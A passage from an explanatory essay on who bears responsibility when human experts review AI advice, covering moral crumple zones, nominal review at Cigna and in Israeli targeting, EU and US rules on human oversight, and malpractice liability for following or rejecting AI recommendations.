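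The aircraft's design made this mistake harder to recognise. Once the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The controls gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing, and at one point one pilot was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

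French investigators listed several causes, including the plane's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew these tubes could ice over and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish thinks the rules of aviation helped put the pilots in this position. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. The autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, the autopilot has worked as certified, and only the pilot is left to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar pattern in hospitals: a chatbot recommends a drug the patient must not take, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job was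 to catch the mistake.

The pilots were partly to blame, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, but she objects to how much of the blame they received. Her evidence comes from official reports and news coverage of a few famous accidents, so it can show that people misplace blame in this way but not how often they do.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. Errors in AI-advised decisions usually come to light slowly, which should help protect the experts involved from blame. But a radiologist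 who misses a bleed that the AI flagged is easier to blame than the technicians were, because she saw the flag and her name is on the report.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

The same accident can involve both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. In the earlier example of the metal clips, nobody had told the radiologist that the software was largely untested on such patients. If an inquiry blames her because she signed the report, the gap remains but is harder to see. A moral crumple zone can also form where there is no gap. If managers cut her reading time to a few seconds despite warnings, they are to blame, and an inquiry that names only her blames the wrong person.

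*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests asking whether the operator could in practice have acted differently, whether she understood the situation well enough, and whether her role demanded too much of her. For an expert who reviews AI advice, this means checking whether she had:

- enough time for the difficulty of the case;
- the information on which the decision should depend, including the system's known weaknesses;
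- the skill to use that information;
- the authority to override the advice;
- freedom to do so without being punished for it.

A missing condition, such as enough time, excuses the expert only if it explains her mistake. A radiologist who has ten seconds to read a scan, notices the bleed and ignores it can't use lack of time as an excuse. The threat of punishment usually reduces blame without removing it, because a doctor should accept a manager's displeasure to prevent a death. In nominal review, by definition, the expert lacks enough time, information or authority.

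### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Its software, PxDx, checked each billed procedure against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If they did not match, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records.

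On these figures, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, they would have taken 5,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 15 doctors over those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Cigna disputes this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group describes PxDx as simple code matching that doesn't use algorithms, AI or machine learning. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of those claims automatically, and takes place after patients have been treated. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the codes, the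 coverage policy and other basic information.

If Cigna is right about the technology, we can learn little from PxDx about trust in opaque AI, though it is still a useful case for studying nominal review. Software can easily check whether a diagnosis is on a list, with no doctor involved. But the denial letters said that the treatment was not "medically necessary", and medical necessity can depend on facts about the patient that the codes leave out.

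For example, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. It rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. An internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

If the reports are accurate, the medical directors had the skill and at least the formal authority to reject a denial, but they lacked the time and information to know when to do so. There is also some evidence of pressure. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, though it says they had no incentive to deny claims. It would be unfair to blame a medical director for overlooking a fact in a file she never saw. But unlike the Air France pilots, who did not know they were making a mistake, she knew she had not read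 the file, so she may well be to blame for signing.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. In March 2025, Courthouse News reported, a federal judge in California let a proposed class action proceed on claims of unfair competition and breach of the duty to act in members' interests. He dismissed a separate claim for the unpaid benefits. In August 2026 the two sides agreed, subject to the court's approval, on a March 15, 2027 deadline for finishing their written arguments about whether the case can be a class action. That agreement, *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), also cites an earlier order that set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

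A committee of the US House of Representatives also asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. ProPublica reported that several state and federal regulators were already examining the practice by then. The California plaintiffs are suing Cigna, not its doctors, so the law has not so far made the reviewers a moral crumple zone in this case.

### Targets approved in 20 seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects to kill. According to the excerpt published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just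 to confirm that the person was male.

An officer making that kind of check can notice that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but cannot tell whether a man is a fighter or a civilian, which matters far more. Twenty seconds might be enough if a photograph could settle the question, so the strongest evidence that this review was nominal is what the officer reportedly looked at, rather than how long the check took.

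The Israeli military denies the allegations. It has said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024) and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law (The Conversation). It also rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of mass killing (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024).

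Analysts may not have followed the rule that they verify each target, and the anonymous officers' testimony may not reflect what most officers did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, checking the underlying intelligence was even more important.

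If the reports are accurate, an officer who could have looked at the intelligence and chose not to is more to blame than one who had no access to it, and the commanders who made the check optional are to blame in both cases. The officers may also suffer. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, warns that being a moral crumple zone can cause *moral injury*, a lasting distress over one's part in a wrong. The risk arises when operators have to decide too quickly or on wrong information and then bear the blame for what the whole system did.

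### One button or two

How responsible people feel for a decision can differ from how responsible they are. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the feeling depends on the number of options a person has. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, an AI system had greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one to choose from.

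The correct action was available in each of the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so a second action was apparently enough to make participants feel more responsible. All four groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so participants with one action did not shift responsibility to the developer.

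The result is a problem for anyone who wants an overseer to be both accurate and responsible. Participants made better decisions only when the AI left them one option. Cutting the options from six to four or two did not measurably help. The restriction that improved safety also weakened the sense of responsibility.

A designer could try to avoid this by adding a useless second button. Faas and colleagues warn that such "pseudo-choices" might make the overseer feel responsible for harm she could not prevent. They think it would be unreasonable to hold the human responsible if an AI system narrowed the options to one good action and one obviously bad one. Their experiment included a similar option, which was to reject every action. It could not resolve the situation, and participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. They did not test whether a useless second option would restore the feeling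 of responsibility, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

The participants were recruited through an online platform and presumably had little experience with drones, and no real drone could crash. Doctors and officers have training, professional duties and often a licence they could lose, so they may feel responsible even when a system leaves them only one option.

People who feel responsible may still fail to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving vehicles in which people generally accepted responsibility while the system drove, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over.

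### Whom lay people blame

An expert's reputation also depends on how outsiders see her role. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two online experiments with 780 people. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly classified a hospital patient as low priority, which led to the patient's death. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

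In the first experiment, 260 people read one of three versions. In the first, the nurse had to authorise each decision. In the second, she supervised the system and could step in, and in the third, the system ran without her. Participants held her about equally responsible in the first two versions, and only the third made a large difference. A hospital that moves a nurse from approving every decision to supervising the system gives her less control over each one, but on this evidence the public would blame her about as much.

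The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system was under *meaningful human control*, which required that the system respond to the reasons people would consider decisive and that someone understand its abilities and limits. When these conditions were not met, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but the nurse's share of responsibility did not measurably change. These effects were small, explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

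This resembles a moral crumple zone, but it does not prove that participants were unfair to the nurse. If she had a real chance of noticing the error, she deserves as much blame when her managers are careless as when they are careful, because their blame does not reduce hers. She deserves less if their carelessness also hid the error from her. The findings are about lay people's reactions to a fictional nurse. Jurors who hear detailed evidence about a radiologist's workflow may respond differently, as the mock-jury experiment suggests.

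### Knowing exactly when to trust AI

It is unfair to expect an expert to recognise every wrong recommendation, even if she meets all five conditions. In *JAMA Health Forum* (2025), Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that physicians now face this expectation. Hospitals expect them to reduce errors by relying on AI, but also hold them responsible for deciding when to override it. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers as calling this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden".

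Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* argues that physicians must avoid relying too much or too little on systems that don't reveal how they reach their conclusions. Checking the output takes extra work, which can contribute to burnout and so to further errors. When a patient is harmed, people consistently see the physician as more liable than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. The article calls this a "no-win" situation.

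The invented example of 10,000 scans shows why the demand is impossible to meet. If the radiologist has no further evidence about the 950 scans on which only the system found a bleed, she can report them all as normal and miss 95 bleeds, or report a bleed on all of them and be wrong 855 times. Anyone who judges her one case at a time, knowing the outcome, will find many mistakes either way.

Using AI well may be within human ability. An expert could ask for a second reading of every scan of a given kind, and a fair assessor would consider whether that policy was reasonable given what she knew. The burden is superhuman only if others judge her by results. According to the research on perceived liability that Patil and colleagues cite, that is a realistic fear.

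They want health care organisations to take over part of the work. Hospitals would give physicians checklists and guidelines for assessing AI output, track what happened to patients, and tell physicians where the system had helped or failed. Simulations would let them practise without endangering anyone.

Tracking is the most promising of these ideas, because no physician sees enough cases to measure a system's errors herself. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, as the Pakistani trial showed. A checklist could make things worse if the hospital gives physicians no extra time to complete it.

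### Accepting the role and refusing the tool

Some professionals would reject much of this sympathy, arguing that a doctor's authority, pay and status come with the duty to make hard decisions under uncertainty, and that doctors were responsible for acting on imperfect tests long before AI. A doctor who thinks a tool is unsafe can ignore it or refuse to use it. If she uses it anyway, she has accepted the risk and cannot complain when people hold her to account.

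Many doctors see themselves as responsible for clinical decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that this responsibility stayed with the physician, and one insisted, "I make the decision". Some of the physicians in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* argued that they should remain responsible because they are legally accountable.

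That last argument assumes that the law holds the right people accountable, which Elish questions. The German trainees' confidence does not prove that they have control, and three of them said they had been at risk of letting AI output strongly influence them in a real case. Still, their attitude is a good reason not to treat every expert as a victim of AI tools. A doctor can accept that she is answerable for her decisions without accepting blame for errors she could not have detected.

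Some experts can refuse to use an AI system more easily than others. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a review of earlier research, reports that some physicians saw no threat to their autonomy as long as adoption was voluntary. A doctor who runs her own practice can stop using a product, but a radiologist whose hospital sends every scan through the software may have to leave her job to avoid it. Refusing may also be bad for patients if the system is more accurate than she is, and she needs error figures from the hospital or the developer to know whether it is.

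The medical directors at Cigna had a stronger reason to refuse. If the reports are right, the directors were denying claims without reading the files, and they did not need error figures to know it. They might have lost their jobs for refusing, but their refusal would not have deprived any patient of a more accurate diagnosis.

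## The case for requiring a human decision-maker

Cigna's doctors reportedly denied claims without reading the files. Even if all those claims deserved to be denied, a patient might still feel wronged because nobody had thought about her case before refusing to pay. The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) defends this kind of complaint in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. She argues that people can have a right to a human decision when life or liberty is at stake, even if human experts agree that an AI system would decide correctly.

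### Owning a decision

Susienka's argument has four main steps:

1. People owe one another *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to everyone simply as a human moral agent.
2. When a decision could cost someone their life or liberty, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person must endorse the judgement as her own and know what it will mean for the individual concerned.
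3. Only a moral agent can do this. An AI system can predict how a treatment will turn out, but it lacks self-consciousness and emotion, and does not share the vulnerability that lets one person feel compassion for another.
4. So if an AI system settles the matter and a human merely reports the result, nobody shows the person recognition respect, even if the result is correct.

The duty is stronger for judges and doctors, because their roles already give them obligations to particular defendants and patients. Susienka distinguishes her worry from the responsibility gap, which usually concerns who should answer for a mistake. Her worry applies even when nobody has made a mistake.

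She also thinks handing over such decisions harms the people who do so. A judge who must apply a law to the defendant in front of her has to keep asking whether the law is fair. Citizens who leave such questions to software may stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society.

According to the abstract on the journal's website, a non-human decision in these cases is an injustice in itself. The claim in the article is more cautious and easier to defend: such decisions risk degrading human dignity, but AI may sometimes still be the best option.

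Most of the dispute is about step 2. A critic could say that respect requires an accurate decision, fair procedures and a chance to be heard, and that who decides matters much less. Susienka replies that a system could treat everyone equally without recognising anyone. She also complains that statistical judgements treat people as data points, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from a probability. The second complaint is wrong, because a 10% chance of a bleed is an excellent reason to look again at this patient's scan. Judges and doctors also generalise from earlier cases when they rely on experience. A better basis for step 2 is that somebody must still decide how much risk justifies jail once the risk score is known, and the defendant can reasonably expect that person to face him and defend the choice.

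### A judge, a doctor and a repeat prescription

The argument is strongest when a judge sentences someone to prison. The defendant has not agreed to the decision and cannot go to another court for a better one. A sentence also condemns what the defendant did, and it is hard to see how software could condemn anyone. Using a risk score as one input need not conflict with this argument, but Susienka says courts have often treated COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as the whole decision.

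Susienka's argument applies less evenly to a doctor's work. A patient whose brain may be bleeding needs a correct reading of the scan, and having a human read it does little for his dignity if the reading is wrong. If he is conscious, he also makes the main treatment decision himself, by giving or refusing consent. He needs the doctor to explain things to him and pay some attention to his fears. The argument applies more clearly when other people decide for a patient or against him, for example by withdrawing life support or, in one of Susienka's own examples, by refusing to cover a life-saving treatment.

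Suppose a woman who has taken the same dose of a blood-pressure drug for years asks for more, and software checks her record and renews the prescription, as an AI system does in a trial in Utah. Step 2 does not apply here, and she would probably rather get her tablets today than wait until next week for a doctor's moral attention. The software might miss a new side effect, but that is a worry about errors rather than dignity. A refusal can be different, because abruptly stopping an epilepsy drug, for example, can endanger a patient's life. The argument could therefore allow software to renew such a prescription but require a clinician to decide on any refusal.

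### When the human is less accurate

The main objection is that requiring a human decision-maker can lead to avoidable deaths. In the earlier invented example, the radiologist detects 90% of bleeds and the better system detects 99%. Among 1,000 patients with a bleed, she would miss 100 and the system would miss 10. Knowing that a human bore the moral weight of the decision would hardly console the families of the 90 additional patients whose bleeds were missed.

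When an AI system is more accurate than the human decision-maker, requiring her to decide can reduce accuracy. Letting her see the system's advice makes this loss smaller but may not remove it. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people working with a system more accurate than they were did worse on average than the system alone. Requiring a human to decide can also cause delay, and a defendant may spend that time in jail.

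Susienka accepts that these harms can outweigh the loss of dignity, and wants public debate to settle where the right should apply. She would also let people choose an AI judge, for instance if human judges have a record of bias against people like them. Her argument still gives a strong reason for a human decision, but other reasons can outweigh it, and ninety extra missed bleeds seem more than enough to do so.

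The objection that people decide less accurately than algorithms is much weaker in court. Nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released, so it is hard to show that a judge is less accurate than a risk score. The case for requiring a human decision is therefore strongest in settings like this, where it is hardest to show that the requirement reduces accuracy.

Whether a judge who relies on a score still owns the decision depends on how she uses it. Suppose two judges receive the same score, which gives a defendant a 30% chance of reoffending. One sees "high risk" on the form and orders detention. The other accepts the 30% because she has no better figure, listens to the defendant, considers whether that risk justifies taking him from his children, and tells him why she thinks it does. Both defer to the system about the risk, but only the second owns the decision. On this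 reading, a judge can defer to the system and still meet Susienka's requirement, provided she defers only about the facts.

Both judges would sign the same order, so both would satisfy a rule that requires a signature. Susienka doubts that a power to override is enough, because reviewers under pressure to conform will seldom use it. She cites a 2019 Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung warns that such reviewers can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

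### Scores that settle a decision

Susienka argues for a moral right and does not claim that current law contains it. The closest legal equivalent is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. That falls short of Susienka's right, because a human might not be involved until after the system has decided.

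A company might try to avoid Article 22 by selling a score and leaving the formal decision to someone else. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

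The CJEU held that Article 22 applies to decisions that are solely automated and have a significant effect. Producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

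A decisive score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human signs off on the decision. But the ruling leaves open how much influence is too much. A high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question, because a loan officer who thinks hard about every file may still follow an accurate score 95% of the time. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, human involvement must include real deliberation. To prove that, a bank would need evidence of what its staff considered, as well as how often they agreed with the score.

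Later cases have strengthened the right to an explanation. In February 2025, the same court ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* that people must be able to understand the procedures and principles that led to an automated decision about them, partly so that they can contest it, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards. The fine enforced the duty to explain decisions more than any right to have a human make them.

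The future of Article 22 is uncertain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider reform. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states then dropped the change. The wider reform was still going through the legislative process in spring 2026.

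### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act has a different purpose. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does not give anyone a right to a human decision. A system can comply while making decisions by itself, if a person can monitor and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers. For a hospital that buys high-risk software to detect bleeds, the duties are as follows:

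1. The developer must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build in controls, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both.
2. It must enable the overseers to understand the software's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system.
3. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
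4. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the software, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the software poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the authorities.

Deployers of AI systems that help make decisions about people in areas such as credit and justice must also tell those people that AI is involved. Before first using such a system, a public body must generally assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how humans will oversee it, though this description is not evidence that the oversight works. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, is stricter. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate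 under the law.

These duties cover several of the conditions for fairly blaming a reviewer. Article 26 mentions competence and authority, but it covers time only if "support" is read to include it, and it does not protect a radiologist whose manager punishes her for overriding the software. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty concerning automation bias falls mainly on developers, although the work setting also causes this bias. Awareness of the bias may not help much, since many of the trained physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice.

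As of December 2026, neither article applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for credit, policing or courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

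Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep using a product put on the market in early 2028 without Articles 14 and 26 ever applying to it, provided the product stays unchanged. The same amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Institutions must now take measures to support employees' knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

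### When an insurer refuses treatment

Some US states have written a narrower rule for health insurance. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

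The law covers ordinary software as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its tool only matches codes. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would not have considered each patient's history. Software may still approve care without a clinician.

An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires more independence. An insurer's medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

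Unlike Article 26, these rules specify what the reviewer has to consider. But they set no minimum review time, so a regulator would have to examine files and working patterns to find out whether a review was nominal. Federal law also exempts many large employers' health plans from state insurance laws.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In 2022 the American policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm's advice, and others called for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people generally cannot provide this oversight, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene.

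His other criticism is that the requirement makes flawed tools look acceptable. An agency that faces objections to a risk score can answer that a human always decides, without addressing whether it should use the score at all. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

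Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could adopt the algorithm. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach for European policy too.

The cardiologists who worked with AMIE caught some of its mistakes, so the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad for the experts considered here. But those cardiologists had the raw data and could question the system, whereas a typical policy requires only that a human be present. Green's proposal suits this mixed evidence because it would require each institution to show that its own oversight works.

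A defender of human decisions could also reply that Green assesses the requirement by the wrong purpose. If Susienka is right, a defendant is entitled to a judge's decision even if the judge never corrects a score. Governments that accept this argument should say so, and should not present the judge as protection against a faulty score.

### Testing whether oversight works

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge the effectiveness of human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people may take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

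Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight among several roles. In their example of AI that looks for bleeds on head scans, a radiologist checks the flags, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for declining performance. Developers can retrain the system, and compliance staff can force them to. The audit could reveal a pattern of missed bleeds that no single radiologist would notice. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that bad designs give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

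Paperwork cannot show whether a particular arrangement for human review works. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that a reviewer's ability to overrule a system cannot be seen in the output and declines when the system is good. A regulator can confirm that a hospital appointed and trained a reviewer, but that is only weak evidence of how the reviewer would respond if the system flagged something incorrectly.

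A hospital could measure how often a radiologist catches the AI's errors by mixing wrong outputs into her normal work, on old scans where it already knows the answer, and counting how many she corrects. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. If one output in 50 is a planted error, she must read 2,500 scans to see 50 of them. If she then catches 40, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

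The hospital must also count how often the reviewer rejects correct outputs. Suppose a system is wrong on 200 of 10,000 scans. The reviewer corrects 160 of those errors but also overrides 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, which adds 294 new errors and raises the total from 200 to 334. If both kinds of error do equal harm, she would have to override fewer than about 1.6% of the correct outputs to improve on the system.

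Courts can run only part of such a test. They could check whether judges notice a score based on another man's criminal record, because the correct answer is known, but not whether judges correctly reject scores based on accurate records, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. Under Green's rule, a court would therefore struggle to justify adopting scores that it relied on judges to correct. Judges deciding alone have no proven accuracy either, but Susienka's argument gives the court a reason to keep its judges without such proof, and no reason to add the scores.

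## Legal liability for following or rejecting AI advice

A law can require a human to make a decision without settling whether that person must pay if the decision injures someone. For doctors, that usually depends on negligence law. Courts have ruled on almost no cases about AI advice, so most of the evidence comes from legal analysis and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

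### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence normally has to prove four things:

- *Duty:* the doctor had an obligation to take reasonable care of the patient.
- *Breach:* the doctor's conduct fell below the *standard of care*, which is what the law expects of a reasonably careful professional in the circumstances.
- *Causation:* the breach led to the injury.
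- *Harm:* the patient suffered an injury for which the law allows compensation.

The radiologist who misses a bleed clearly owes her patient a duty of care, and his brain damage counts as harm. Her lawyers might dispute causation by arguing that the bleed would have done the same damage without the clot-dissolving drug. But the main dispute is likely to be over whether she breached her duty, because careful radiologists also miss some bleeds and her mistake does not prove that she was careless.

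Countries differ in who judges whether a doctor was negligent. In the United States, a lay jury usually chooses between medical experts hired by the two sides. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In England, a judge applies a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently (Berz, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, 2026). Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis.

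All three legal systems compare a doctor with other doctors, so departing from normal practice carries a legal risk. This makes it hard for a doctor to decide whether to follow an unusual AI recommendation.

### A prediction about standard care

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyses eight versions of this situation. They differ in whether an AI system recommends the standard treatment or a nonstandard one, whether the recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the doctor accepts it. In four versions the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury and no claim. In the other four, the doctor accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice, and the patient is injured.

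Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports the conclusion that a doctor would be liable only if she departed from standard care and an injury followed. Suppose an AI system correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who rejects the advice and gives the normal dose is not liable, although the higher dose would have helped her patient. If the recommendation is wrong and she follows it, she is liable for any resulting injury, even though the system suggested the dose.

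On this analysis, the legally safest way for doctors to use AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for what they would have done anyway. That wastes much of its value, because a system that is better than doctors will sometimes recommend things they would not, and they would have a legal reason to ignore those recommendations.

Price and colleagues expected the law to change. They predicted that doctors would be able to defend a nonstandard treatment by citing AI advice well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting such advice (quoted in HealthExec). In an October 2025 interview with Medical Economics, Gerke still considered confirmation the safest use of AI, though she thought jurors might come to see following AI as the reasonable choice.

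### Mock jurors and the nonstandard dose

American juries have considerable freedom to decide what is reasonable, so the prediction depends partly on what ordinary people think. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested it in March 2020 with a sample chosen to represent US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding people who failed comprehension checks.

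Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

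Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults. In 2023 and 2024 they also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows the average ratings from both studies beside the 2019 prediction.

| AI recommendation and response | Dose given | Liable under the 2019 analysis? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
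|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The figure is almost certainly 6.07, which fits the confidence intervals printed with it.)

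US participants gave doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI, a pattern that Tobia and colleagues call "follow both". In 2020, following the AI raised ratings by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who followed AI advice to give a nonstandard dose was therefore rated higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Most participants seem to have valued both considerations, rather than some trusting AI and others trusting custom, since 77% rated both at or above the midpoint of a scale of importance.

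When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, the doctor can follow the advice or give standard care, but not both. Price and colleagues expected her to be much safer from liability if she rejected the advice. The participants in 2020 rated her slightly higher if she accepted it, and in 2023 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Lay people therefore seem less attached to standard care than Price and colleagues assumed.

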